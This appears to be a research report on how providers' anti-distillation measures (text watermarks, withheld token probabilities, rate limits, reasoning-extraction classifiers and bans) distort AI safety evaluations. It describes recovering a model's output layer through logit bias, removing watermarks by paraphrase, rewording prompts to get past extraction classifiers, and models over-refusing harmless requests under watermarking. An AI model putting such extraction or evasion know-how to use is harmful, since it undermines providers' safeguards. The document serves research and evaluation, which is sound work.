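Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces the method to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In Aaronson's scheme, the software combines the key with the last few tokens to calculate a number u between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. It then picks the token with the largest u^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. Suppose a model gives "overcast" 60 percent and "grey" 40 percent, and the key produces 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey". The results are 0.32 and 0.41, so the software picks "grey". With another key or other preceding words, "overcast" might win. Across all possible keys, each word's chance of winning equals the probability the model gave it.

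Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text holds a tournament instead. For each recent context, the key gives every candidate token a string of bits, one for each layer of the tournament. The software draws candidates from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. In each pair, a candidate whose bit is 1 beats one whose bit is 0, and chance breaks ties. The winners meet in the next layer, which uses the next bit. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) gives the default as 30 layers with two candidates per match. A full tournament of that size would need about a billion candidates, but software can get the same result from a formula that *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) sets out. Each layer changes a token's probability from p to

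p · (1 + g − r)

where g is the token's bit and r is the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1.

The detector can work without the language model. It uses the key to recalculate the bits of the tokens in a passage and counts how many are ones. At 30 layers, a passage of 200 tokens has 6,000 bits. In unmarked text, about 3,000 of them are ones, with a standard deviation of 39. If the watermark raised the share to 52 percent, the detector would find 3,120 ones, about three standard deviations above the unmarked average. At 400 tokens, the surplus would exceed four standard deviations.

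The pattern is weaker where the model has little choice of words, as in exact code or arithmetic. Detection of OpenAI's own watermark, textGrain, also depends on the text's length and how much it has been edited. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token ones, at a target false-positive rate of 1 percent. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics.

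### Which APIs mark their text

In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* found a text watermark at Google but none in use at Anthropic or OpenAI. The EU AI Act then changed this by requiring providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. Anthropic cites the law as its reason for marking text and does not present the watermark as a defense against copying.

| Provider | Text from the API | Customer's choice |
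|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Marked worldwide on 19 Claude models | No opt-out announced |
| Google | Marked, according to replies on its developer forum | No request setting needed |
| OpenAI | Unmarked by default | Customers can turn marking on for some models |
| SpaceXSI, which makes the Grok models | Marked by default | Team administrators can opt out |

The Anthropic entry comes from Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, and the Grok entry from SpaceXSI's *Output Watermarking*. In the forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, developers were first told that API text had no watermark and that Google planned none, but a correction in August 2026 reversed this. Google later added that it does not publish a watermarking start date for each model and that responses contain no field indicating a watermark.

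Whether a provider publishes the date it began watermarking a model matters for replication. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) found no sign of SynthID-Text on the API for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so Google must have added the watermark to its API later. In August Anthropic announced that it would add watermarks to older models over the coming months, and by December it listed Fable 5 as watermarked. A team that repeats a June study of Fable 5 may therefore get words chosen by a different procedure, even though the model name is the same.

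On six older Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may also be unreliable if the user changes the temperature or limits which tokens the model may choose from. Two studies of these models at different temperatures may therefore differ in watermarking as well. Researchers can't rely on these settings to remove the watermark, because Anthropic says only that it may be missing.

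Anthropic offers its watermark detector to eligible independent researchers in a private preview, and OpenAI accepts applications from researchers to use its own. A researcher testing a model through a reseller, or testing a rival model that might be forwarding requests to Claude, could use Anthropic's detector to check the answers for Claude's watermark.

### Tracing a copied model

A student model trained on a teacher model's watermarked text can pick up the watermark. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call the trace that watermarked training text leaves in a model "radioactivity". They fine-tuned models on instructions and answers from a watermarked teacher, then tested whether the students favored the same words as the teacher's watermark key. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), which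 reprints the study as a chapter, reports that they could detect the trace when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. The p-value was below 0.00001, so a model never trained on watermarked text would show a pattern this strong less than once in 100,000 tests. Without a watermark, they found it hard to detect in realistic conditions that a student had been trained on a teacher's text.

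The trace can reach a student model that never receives the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), an evaluator model only scored the student's attempts, but its scores favored a hidden pattern in the form of the answers and the way the student solved problems, and the student learned that pattern. A provider can therefore also trace copiers who use its model as a grader, but only if it builds the pattern into the scores.

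*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) designs the mark specifically for students. It starts from an older kind of watermark, in which the key puts some tokens on a "green list" and the software raises their scores. The new method borrows the proxy student from antidistillation sampling but uses it to find and favor the tokens that, after the proxy trained on them, would most increase its use of green-list tokens, so that a real student is more likely to pick up the mark.

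A copier can try to remove a watermark by having another model reword the text. Raschka notes that this works but may make the text worse, since the copier has to change many words without knowing which ones carry the mark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that student models lost a learned watermark when fine-tuned on normal text, and that they needed many samples to learn marks that distort the text little. In *Radioactive Feedback*, by contrast, the mark stayed detectable through continued training, though targeted removal weakened it. How long a trace lasts seems to depend on the type of mark and on what the copier does next.

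Even a clear trace of Claude's watermark in a student model does not prove misconduct. People publish text written with Claude all over the internet, so a developer could train on some of it without opening an Anthropic account. Anthropic says that nothing in its watermark or key identifies a user. The trace could suggest that Claude wrote some of the training data, but it would not show who collected the data or whether they had permission.

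### Unbiased on average, biased under one key

A watermark is distortion-free if, averaged over all possible keys, it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) proposed such watermarks in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*. SynthID-Text is also distortion-free when each match has two competitors. Each bit is as likely to be 1 as 0, so g and r both average one half, and the factor 1 + g − r averages 1. With more competitors per match, the watermark is stronger but no longer distortion-free, as *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) explains.

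A researcher usually gets every answer under the provider's one key. Suppose a model without a watermark would refuse a certain request 80 percent of the time. Under Aaronson's scheme, the key and the prompt fix the first token, which fixes the context for the second, and so on, so all repeated answers are identical. For about 80 percent of keys, that answer is a refusal. A team that sends the request 100 times will therefore measure a refusal rate of either 100 or 0 percent. The watermark is still distortion-free by definition, because the refusal rate averaged over all keys is 80 percent.

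*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) makes this distinction formally, with separate guarantees for one token, for one whole answer and for many answers together. The strongest guarantee holds if the software never reuses the same combination of key and context. The paper proves that under existing schemes such reuse becomes inevitable with enough requests. Repeated sampling causes reuse immediately, because every answer starts from the same prompt.

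SynthID-Text leaves some randomness after the key has set the bits, so repeated answers can differ, and *MirrorMark* (2026) credits it with more diversity than Aaronson's scheme. But the answers still share a bias. Suppose whether the model refuses depends on its first word, which is "Sorry" with 80 percent probability and "Sure" with 20. After one layer, a quarter of keys raise "Sorry" to 96 percent, a quarter lower it to 64 percent, and half leave it at 80. Each further layer repeats the process on the new probabilities. After 30 layers, the calculated correlation between the first words of two answers is above 0.9, so the first word is almost fixed under most keys.

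Whole answers should vary much more than this, because a model can refuse in many ways and may reason at length before settling on an answer. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* uses the four preceding tokens as context in its experiments. With that setting, the key produces new bits for each answer once two answers have diverged by a few words. The correlation in an outcome such as refusal could therefore be far below 0.9, but there is no published figure for Claude.

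Anthropic's explanation is unclear about whether repeated answers to the same prompt are independent. Anthropic compares the watermark to a board game in which players replace dice with the digits of pi, starting from a randomly chosen digit. If every answer had its own random start, repeated answers would be independent. But in the same article, Anthropic writes that the key and the preceding words determine the next word, and these are the same each time someone repeats a prompt.

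### What a correlated sample is worth

If any two of n answers have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent answers. The effective sample size is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 answers with a correlation of ρ = 0.05 between them, the effective sample size is 100/5.95, or about 17. If the true rate of compliance with a dangerous request is 5 percent, the standard error is 5.3 percentage points, instead of 2.2 for independent answers. Sampling more answers barely helps, because the effective sample size is still only about 20 with a thousand answers and can't exceed 1/ρ, which is also 20.

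The team cannot detect this bias in its own data, because answers generated under one key look like independent draws from slightly wrong probabilities. A second team using the same key would confirm the wrong rate.

Tests that use many prompts are less affected. With 500 prompts and 10 answers to each, a correlation of 0.05 among answers to the same prompt reduces 5,000 answers to the equivalent of about 3,450 independent answers. This assumes that different prompts give the key different contexts. If the provider's software puts the same formatting tokens before every answer and treats them as context, the key would push the first word the same way for all 500 prompts, and the errors would no longer cancel out across prompts.

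Searches for rare behavior depend heavily on independent attempts. If a model does something dangerous in one answer out of 1,000, then 1,000 independent answers have a 63 percent chance of revealing it at least once. Under Aaronson's scheme, all 1,000 answers would be the same, so the chance would be 0.1 percent.

A watermark can lower best-of-k scores, or pass@k, without lowering average accuracy. Suppose a model solves each problem in 2 percent of attempts, which gives a pass@64 of 73 percent. If a watermark key raises that rate to 4 percent on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the others, the average is still 2 percent, but pass@64 falls to 46 percent. Evaluators who use this score to estimate what a persistent attacker could achieve would underestimate the danger from attackers who can vary their prompts.

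### Masking repeated contexts, and separate keys for each user

A provider can reduce the problem by masking repeated contexts. The software records each context it has watermarked, and when one comes up again, it picks the next token with ordinary random numbers. If the record covers only the current answer, the same biased choice isn't repeated within that answer, but each new answer starts with an empty record and the same bias. Repeated answers are independent only if the record carries over from one answer to the next. Most answers to a repeated prompt would then begin without a watermark, leaving less watermarked text to detect.

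*TextSeal* (2026), a watermark intended for protection against distillation, takes another approach and uses two keys to restore some of the lost diversity.

Giving each user a separate key would let a provider trace a student model back to the account that collected its training data. But the provider would have to test many more keys. With a million accounts, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would wrongly implicate about ten, so the provider would need much stronger evidence than for a single key. Users would also lose the anonymity that Anthropic now promises, because anyone with the keys could link a published transcript to an account.

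Separate keys would let researchers see errors that a shared key hides. With a true refusal rate of 80 percent and a correlation of 0.05, the rates measured by two laboratories would typically differ by about 13 points, no matter how many answers each collected. The laboratories might report a failed replication when only their keys differed. But they could also average their results. Ten accounts with 100 answers each would be worth about 168 independent answers, compared with 20 for 1,000 answers under one key. However, harmless benchmarking looked like distillation in Khilar's study because it was spread over ten accounts.

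### Quality ratings and refusals

The main evidence that watermarks are harmless comes from tests of quality. Google DeepMind applied SynthID-Text to some of its Gemini chatbot's live traffic and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for marked and unmarked answers. According to Anthropic, the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and people who compared the answers side by side saw none either. Anthropic also found no effect on content, creativity or readability in its internal tests.

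These results support the claim that a single answer is as good with a watermark as without one. They provide little evidence about repeated sampling, because a user who rates one answer would not notice if the next hundred people to send the same prompt got similar answers. The ratings also come from ordinary conversations, where dangerous requests are rare, so they don't measure how a model responds to those requests.

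Verma (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, measured safety directly in several models under two watermarking schemes. Some models became more helpful but less safe, while others refused too many harmless requests. The shifts remained after Verma controlled for perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so a general loss of quality does not explain them. The shifts also differed between models, so the results cannot be used to predict how far Claude's or Gemini's refusal rates would move, or in which direction. With a distortion-free watermark, a shift measured under one key might also reverse under another.

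Verma's remedy is to generate several watermarked answers and have a separate model choose the best-aligned one. Two to four candidates were enough to restore most of the original scores for truthfulness, safety and helpfulness, and the watermark remained detectable. A provider would have to pay for the extra answers. Evaluators would also be testing the watermarked model and the selection model together. Even if average scores were similar, rare harmful answers might occur more or less often than before.

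## Withheld token probabilities

Researchers would often not need to sample repeatedly if APIs returned the model's token probabilities. The model computes these from its logits with the softmax function: p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), where z_v is the logit, or raw score, of token v and the sum is over every token u in the vocabulary. APIs that release probabilities usually give them as logarithms, called logprobs, and only for the few most likely tokens.

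A copier learns more from one list of probabilities than from one answer, which contains only the token the model happened to draw. If a teacher model would continue a sentence with "refund" 60 percent of the time and "credit" 40 percent, a copier needs about 96 answers to estimate the 60 percent with a standard error of 5 points. With probabilities, a single request gives both numbers exactly. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, a commentary on what AI companies leave out of their APIs, also says that distillation takes longer without probabilities because each example carries less information. But with enough sampled text, a student gets the same training signal on average, so withholding the probabilities increases the number of samples a copier needs but doesn't prevent copying.

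### The extraction papers of 2024

In March 2024 two teams showed that probabilities also reveal facts about the model itself. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h numbers by a matrix W to get the logits. The model's width, h, is much smaller than its vocabulary. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while Meta's LLaMA models have widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Since every list of logits is computed from only h numbers, in any collection of more than h complete lists, the extra ones are combinations of the others. An outsider can therefore find h by counting how many lists are independent, and can use the same lists to work out W, up to a linear transformation.

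In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered W for two older OpenAI models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12, with OpenAI's permission. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, but withheld them at OpenAI's request. They estimated that extracting the full matrices for these versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not extract them. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently published an estimate of about 4,096 for the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which cost them under $1,000 to obtain.

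The APIs of the time returned only the top few probabilities. Both teams got the rest through logit bias, a setting that lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. They raised a token's score by a known amount so that the API would return its probability, then corrected for the increase.

W is only one layer of a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract another layer and no immediate practical consequences of learning W. They left open whether such attacks threaten companies more than distillation does. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to see the leak as a feature that companies might keep, because customers can use the same data to check which model an API is running and notice unannounced updates.

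OpenAI had already stopped returning probabilities for the user's own prompt in 2023. After the two teams' discovery, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, logit bias no longer affects the probabilities that OpenAI returns. These changes protected the weights but did little against distillation, because a copier can train on the top few probabilities without using logit bias.

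### Who still returns probabilities

By late 2026 OpenAI and Google had withdrawn probabilities from many of their newer models, and Anthropic had never offered them.

| Provider | Models that return probabilities | Models that do not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, apparently, with reasoning switched off | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the other three with reasoning on |
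| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to a developer | Gemini 3.x models |
| Anthropic | None | All Claude models |

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the lack of log probabilities among the changes in GPT-6 Astra, which came out on September 3. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log probabilities from requests unless reasoning is off. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in the other three models, which implies that those models can still return log probabilities. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2 does not mention log probabilities.

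Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* received token probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, though requests for two or more alternatives per token often ended in a server error. The claim in O'Reilly's commentary that OpenAI provides no probabilities for GPT-5 models is therefore too broad.

Google offered token probabilities and then withdrew them from newer models within about a year. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced them on Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, in July 2025 as a way to see why Gemini chose one word over another. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* then reported that they had stopped working overnight on the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. A team that had measured either model's confidence before the change could not have repeated the study afterward, even with the same model name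 and account. When a developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, a reply apparently from Google staff said that the API was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

Anthropic lets developers use OpenAI's software with Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the API ignores requests for token probabilities and leaves that field in the response empty. It returns no error, so a researcher who adapts a script from another provider has to check that the response contains the probabilities.

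None of these documents gives copying as the reason. OpenAI withholds probabilities for its most capable GPT-6 model but provides them for some cheaper ones, which is consistent with a defense against distillation. It is also consistent with a technical explanation, because probabilities are less informative when a model reasons before it answers. Suppose half of a model's reasoning traces conclude that the answer is A and half that it is B, and the model then gives 99 percent probability to whichever answer the trace reached. A single request would suggest near certainty, although the model picks each answer only half the time.

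Switching reasoning off avoids this problem, but customers mostly use these models with reasoning on for hard tasks. A model's confidence without reasoning may be a poor guide to its confidence with reasoning.

### What researchers lose

The log probabilities of a reply's tokens add up to that of the whole reply, so a researcher can write a safe and a dangerous reply to the same prompt and calculate which one the model is more likely to give, and by how much. This requires probabilities for text the researcher submits. OpenAI's main API returns them only for text the model writes, according to its reference page, *Create a model response*. On models that allow it, researchers can still compare the probabilities of the letters A to D as the first token of a multiple-choice answer, but they cannot score a whole reply they wrote themselves.

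Measuring calibration becomes more expensive and less accurate when token probabilities are withheld. Researchers can instead ask each question several times and treat the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. A perfectly calibrated model might give its preferred answer a probability of 90 percent on every question and be right on 90 percent of them. With ten samples per question, all ten will agree on about 35 percent of the questions. The researchers would record full confidence on those but find the model right only 90 percent of the time, so it would look overconfident when it isn't. Asking the model to state its confidence takes one request, but the stated confidence may differ from the probabilities behind its answers.

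Withholding token probabilities also makes small changes in a model hard to detect. If an update raises the chance of a particular first word from 5 to 5.5 percent, one reading of the probability before the update and one after would show the change. Without those readings, a team would have to sample about 16,000 answers from each version for the difference to reach two standard errors. Researchers who use probabilities to detect changes still have to allow for some variation, because Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API gave slightly different probabilities for identical requests, possibly because copies of the model ran on different hardware.

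### The cost of measuring a rare behavior

Withholding token probabilities most affects estimates of rare behaviors. If a behavior has probability p, an estimate from n independent answers has a relative standard error of √((1 − p)/(np)). For p = 1 in 10,000, a relative standard error of 20 percent requires about 250,000 answers, in which the behavior would appear about 25 times on average.

At GPT-6 Sol's standard price of $10 per million output tokens, 250,000 answers of 500 tokens would cost $1,250, plus a little for the prompts. Many research groups could afford that. The number of requests is a bigger obstacle, because it exceeds the roughly 150,000 exchanges on which Anthropic based its February accusation against DeepSeek. Measuring the behavior on 100 prompts would take 25 million answers, more than the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to the three Chinese laboratories combined.

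If an API scored submitted text, a researcher could get the probability of a fixed continuation in a single request, however small that probability was. For example, five tokens with a probability of 16 percent each have a joint probability of about 1 in 10,000, which the researcher could calculate by multiplying the five numbers. A watermark can also make answers correlated, but this would not affect the probabilities if the company calculated them before applying the watermark key.

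A behavior usually covers many possible texts. A model can help with a dangerous request in millions of wordings. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping, spread evenly over a million answers, each answer would have a probability of 1 in 10 billion, and scoring one of them would understate the risk a millionfold. Scoring only a typical opening, such as "Sure, here is", can overstate or understate the risk, because the model may use those words and then give nothing dangerous, or may help without using them. For a model that reasons before answering, researchers would also need to average over many possible reasoning traces.

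Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, can close much of this gap. The researchers change the prompt from x to x′ so that the behavior becomes common, and collect answers to x′. They weight each answer y that shows the behavior by p(y | x)/p(y | x′) and every other answer by zero. The average weight estimates how often the behavior occurs with the original prompt, as long as every answer that shows the behavior and is possible under x is also possible under x′.

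Suppose half of the answers to x′ show the behavior, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under x. The estimate is then 1 in 10,000, and 25 answers give a relative error of 20 percent. A real estimate would need far more answers, because small differences in probability at each token multiply over a long text, and a few answers can dominate the average. The method also requires scoring the same text under both prompts, which the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces described above do not offer.

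### Releasing part of the information

A company could release less than the full list of token probabilities. Carlini and colleagues measured how much several restricted interfaces leaked when users could also set a logit bias. The middle column shows their rates applied to a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Probabilities returned | Requests to recover all logits for one prompt | Bits of precision |
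|---|---|---|
| Top five | 25,000 | 23.0 |
| Top one | 100,000 | 6.1 |
| None | 370,000 | 18.0 |

Hiding the probabilities while keeping logit bias made recovery about 15 times as expensive but did not stop it. Finlayson and colleagues calculated that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, enough data to identify the output layer would cost about $410 with the top five probabilities and $16,384 without any. Neither team measured how useful each interface would be to an evaluator. Removing logit bias would probably harm safety research less than removing probabilities would, though Carlini and colleagues point out that developers also have legitimate uses for logit bias.

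If an API returns only the top 20 token probabilities, researchers can still run most multiple-choice tests and see how sure a model is of its next word. They can learn little about rare behaviors, because a token outside the list could have any probability up to that of the 20th. According to O'Reilly's commentary, 20 values are also often too few for sorting text into many categories. People copying the model lose less, since the top values usually cover most of the probability. The same commentary calls distillation from such lists possible but suboptimal.

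The effect of rounding depends on what the company rounds. If it rounds probabilities to whole percentages, calibration studies remain possible, but a probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes zero. If it rounds the natural logarithm to the nearest 0.1, each token's probability is off by at most about 5 percent, however rare the token is. Over a 20-token reply, the combined error would typically be about 13 percent, still better than 250,000 samples could achieve for a rare reply. Rounding could obscure a model's width, because the 2024 method has to distinguish real patterns in the lists from tiny numerical errors. It would hardly hinder distillation, since a student model doesn't need exact values. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* described OpenAI's values as "quantized", meaning rounded to fixed steps, but OpenAI has not confirmed this in its API reference.

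**Added noise.** Carlini and colleagues write that enough noise would prevent their attack but could make the model less useful. If the company adds fresh noise to every response, anyone can average it away by repeating the query. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log probability of a reply, averaging seven readings brings the error below 20 percent. If the noise is fixed for each prompt and text, repetition doesn't help, but researchers could still average over many prompts, or compare two versions of a model if the company kept the noise unchanged between them. A student model trained on many prompts would average out much of either kind of noise.

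An API that scored only submitted text would return one number, the total log probability of a reply that the user supplies. Researchers could again score fixed answers, and could use importance sampling. A copier would get one number per request instead of 20 for every token, but could still use the scores to rank a student model's answers. A copier could also rebuild the full list of next-token probabilities by submitting every token in the vocabulary as a one-token reply. An attacker could adjust a prompt until the score of a harmful reply rose. For models with hidden reasoning, the company would have to generate several reasoning traces and average the scores, which would make each request more expensive.

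Any of these could come with a quota. Google has tried one, but a user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reported reaching the daily limit after three requests, far too few for a study. A quota of 10,000 scored replies a day would let a team score every option in a multiple-choice test of 2,500 questions with four options each. Under the same quota, a copier would need ten days, or ten accounts for one day, to rebuild the full list of token probabilities for a single position in a text.

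## Rate limits, account checks and bans

Some defenses restrict access to a model without changing its answers. Providers set quotas for each account, check who owns it, block certain requests and close accounts they suspect of copying the model. As a result, some of a researcher's requests go unanswered, and which ones can depend on the account and on the wording of the test.

### Limits on requests, tokens and spending

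Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and on monthly spending. The lowest standard caps allow 1,000 to 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the model. New organizations may start with lower limits until they build up a usage history. Anthropic describes this as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse, but gives no figures for the starting limits.

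Suppose a team tests a model as an agent on 1,000 tasks, with 8 attempts per task and 50 turns per attempt. Every turn is a separate request, so the test needs 400,000 requests. At 1,000 requests a minute, the test would take under 7 hours. If a new account could send only 50 a minute, it would take 5.6 days.

Caps on tokens and spending can matter more than caps on requests. If the model writes 500 tokens per turn, the test produces 200 million output tokens. The lowest standard cap for Claude Fable 5.2 is 100,000 output tokens a minute, so the test would take at least 33 hours. Anthropic's entry tier also limits spending to $500 a month. Even at OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol price of $10 per million output tokens, the output alone would cost $2,000, or four months' allowance. The next tier allows $1,000 a month and the one above it $200,000. Anthropic raises an organization's tier automatically as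 its usage grows. According to Anthropic's help pages, customers can also ask for higher limits once they use at least half of their current limits.

A ramp limit lets an organization's usage exceed its recent peak by only a set amount each minute, so a script that starts hundreds of tasks at once may get errors while still below its other limits. If the script records those errors as failed tasks, the model's score falls. Teams whose prompts don't depend on each other can avoid the ramp limit by submitting them in batches of up to 100,000. Batches work poorly for agent tests, because each turn depends on the result of the previous one.

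Low starting limits make quick bans more effective. According to 许, Anthropic acted against some accounts less than two hours after they began extracting reasoning. In two hours, a copier could collect 120,000 answers at 1,000 requests a minute, but only 6,000 at 50 a minute. A copier can still collect many answers by using many accounts. In February, Anthropic described a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. At 6,000 answers each, 20,000 accounts could collect 120 million.

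Per-account limits are therefore a weak defense against organized copying. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges each, and the users in the July campaign against OpenAI averaged four prompts each. An evaluator who runs the agent test above from one account sends about 600 times as many requests as the average account in the February campaigns.

### Warning signs that evaluators share with copiers

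The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for the first three patterns of use in the table below. The others come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of the campaigns against them.

| Warning sign | Named by | What an evaluation does |
|---|---|---|
| A new account immediately uses its maximum | Joint advisory | A team may open an account for one study and start the whole test at once |
| Throughput on the scale of a large company | Joint advisory | An agent test can send hundreds of thousands of requests in a day |
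| Heavy use compared with the price of the subscription | Joint advisory | Rare if the team pays by the token, but possible when it tests a chat or coding app on a flat-rate plan |
| Massive, repetitive volume in a few areas | Anthropic | Most benchmarks send many similar prompts on one subject |
| Coordinated timing and shared payment methods across accounts | Anthropic | Colleagues may schedule jobs on several accounts that one university pays for |
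| Requests to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, or to grade answers by a rubric | Anthropic | Evaluators often ask for both |
| Coordinated attempts to make the model reproduce its hidden reasoning | OpenAI | Rare, except in studies of whether reasoning can leak |

The usage signs in the advisory don't distinguish well between copiers and honest researchers, since a university team with a deadline has good reason to use a new account at full speed. Coordination across hundreds of accounts is better evidence of copying, because an honest team seldom needs so many. But Khilar found that harmless benchmarks spread over just three or ten accounts can also cause a false alarm. Evaluators can avoid appearing coordinated by using one account, but that account then shows a much higher volume.

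Evaluators who compare models can also look like companies trying to copy them. The agencies say that Chinese companies spread their requests across several providers and use aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one interface and hide details about the user. An evaluator comparing Claude, GPT and Gemini also uses several providers, sending each the same prompts, often in the same week and perhaps through an aggregator. The agencies recommend that providers, cloud companies and aggregators pool their records to find copying campaigns. Anthropic already shares technical indicators of copying with other laboratories and cloud companies, so if one company wrongly flags an evaluator, others could come to suspect the same evaluator.

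### Classifiers for extraction attempts

Anthropic and OpenAI also screen individual requests for attempts to obtain hidden reasoning. 许 reports that Anthropic's two-stage classifier has caught requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or write it between particular tags. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists more ordinary triggers, such as a scratchpad that the model fills in before it answers, or a field called "reasoning" in structured output. The wording may be in a system prompt or tool description, where an evaluator using someone else's test software could easily miss it.

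Safety researchers have often used scratchpads to see whether a model plans to deceive its user. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation or reading the summary of the model's reasoning instead. Neither is an exact substitute, because an explanation given after the answer may differ from what the model would have written in a scratchpad, and a summary may leave out the plan. A team that changes the prompt to avoid a block is no longer repeating the original study.

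Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, close to that of its safeguards against help with biological weapons. If the errors were spread evenly, a test with 10,000 requests would have at most about ten wrongful blocks, but errors are more likely to cluster in tests that resemble extraction. If one in every 2,000 legitimate requests came from a study that uses a scratchpad, the classifier could block all of them and add only 0.05 percentage points to its overall false-positive rate.

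Wrongful blocks would disrupt long agent tests even if they were spread evenly. If each request had a 0.1 percent chance of being wrongly blocked, a 50-turn attempt would have a 4.9 percent chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of at least one block. In the test described above, blocks would interrupt about 390 of the 8,000 attempts.

Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated extraction attempts more expensive. The charge applies to requests blocked before any output for biology, frontier LLM development or reasoning extraction, where Anthropic measures few false positives. It does not apply to cybersecurity, where harmless work may trigger the filter more often. The charge covers only input, so it is usually small, but late in an agent test the input can include a long history. Evaluators who use Inspect, the evaluation software made by the UK's AI Security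 Institute (UK AISI), may also underestimate the bill, because its cost estimates leave out attempts that a classifier blocked before any output.

Blocked requests also count against an account's rate limits, and Anthropic tightens the limits of accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Many evaluation scripts automatically resend failed requests, so if a script treats a block as a failure, an honest team could look like it is repeatedly trying to extract reasoning. Anthropic advises users to reword the prompt instead, and to contact support if the new version is also blocked.

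### How missing answers bias a score

When a classifier blocks a request, the API returns a normal response instead of an error, with "refusal" as the reason the answer stopped. A script that looks only for errors will pass an empty answer to the grader. In a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, the grader may count the block as the model's own refusal. The response usually includes the category of the block, so evaluators who save it can distinguish blocks from the model's own refusals.

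Leaving out blocked answers biases the score if their average would have differed from that of the rest. If a share m of the answers is missing, the error is m × (A − B), where A is the average score of the answers received and B is the average score the missing ones would have had.

Suppose a team tests a model for deception with 800 plain prompts and 200 that include a scratchpad. With no prompts blocked, the model would deceive in 5 percent of the plain cases and 30 percent of the scratchpad cases, or 100 of the 1,000. A classifier blocks half of the scratchpad prompts, and the blocked prompts are typical of that group. The team then sees 40 deceptive answers to plain prompts and 30 to scratchpad prompts.

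| How the team treats the 100 blocked prompts | Measured rate of deception |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 7.8% |
| Counts them as honest answers | 7.0% |
| Leaves them out but keeps the original 80:20 weighting of the two groups | 10.0% |
| Reports the lowest and highest possible rates | 7.0–17.0% |

Weighting recovers the true rate only if the blocks within each group are unrelated to what the model would have written. They may be related, because Anthropic's classifiers can also stop an answer after the model has begun writing. If they stop the most detailed scratchpads most often, and those contain the clearest plans to deceive, the weighted result will still be too low. The range from 7 to 17 percent does not depend on this assumption, but a range that wide is often not enough to rank two models.

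When a block triggers a fallback to another model, one false alarm can affect several answers. Anthropic's API stores which model took over a conversation for about an hour, and can send later requests in that conversation directly to that model. The conversation is identified by a hash, a short code calculated from the text so far. A researcher who samples many continuations of the same history could therefore get most of them from the fallback model after a single block. Evaluators can avoid this by switching fallback off, but more answers will then be missing.

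### Bans and mistaken accusations

Anthropic reported in October that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written news brief, OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation. Neither figure includes a count of mistaken bans.

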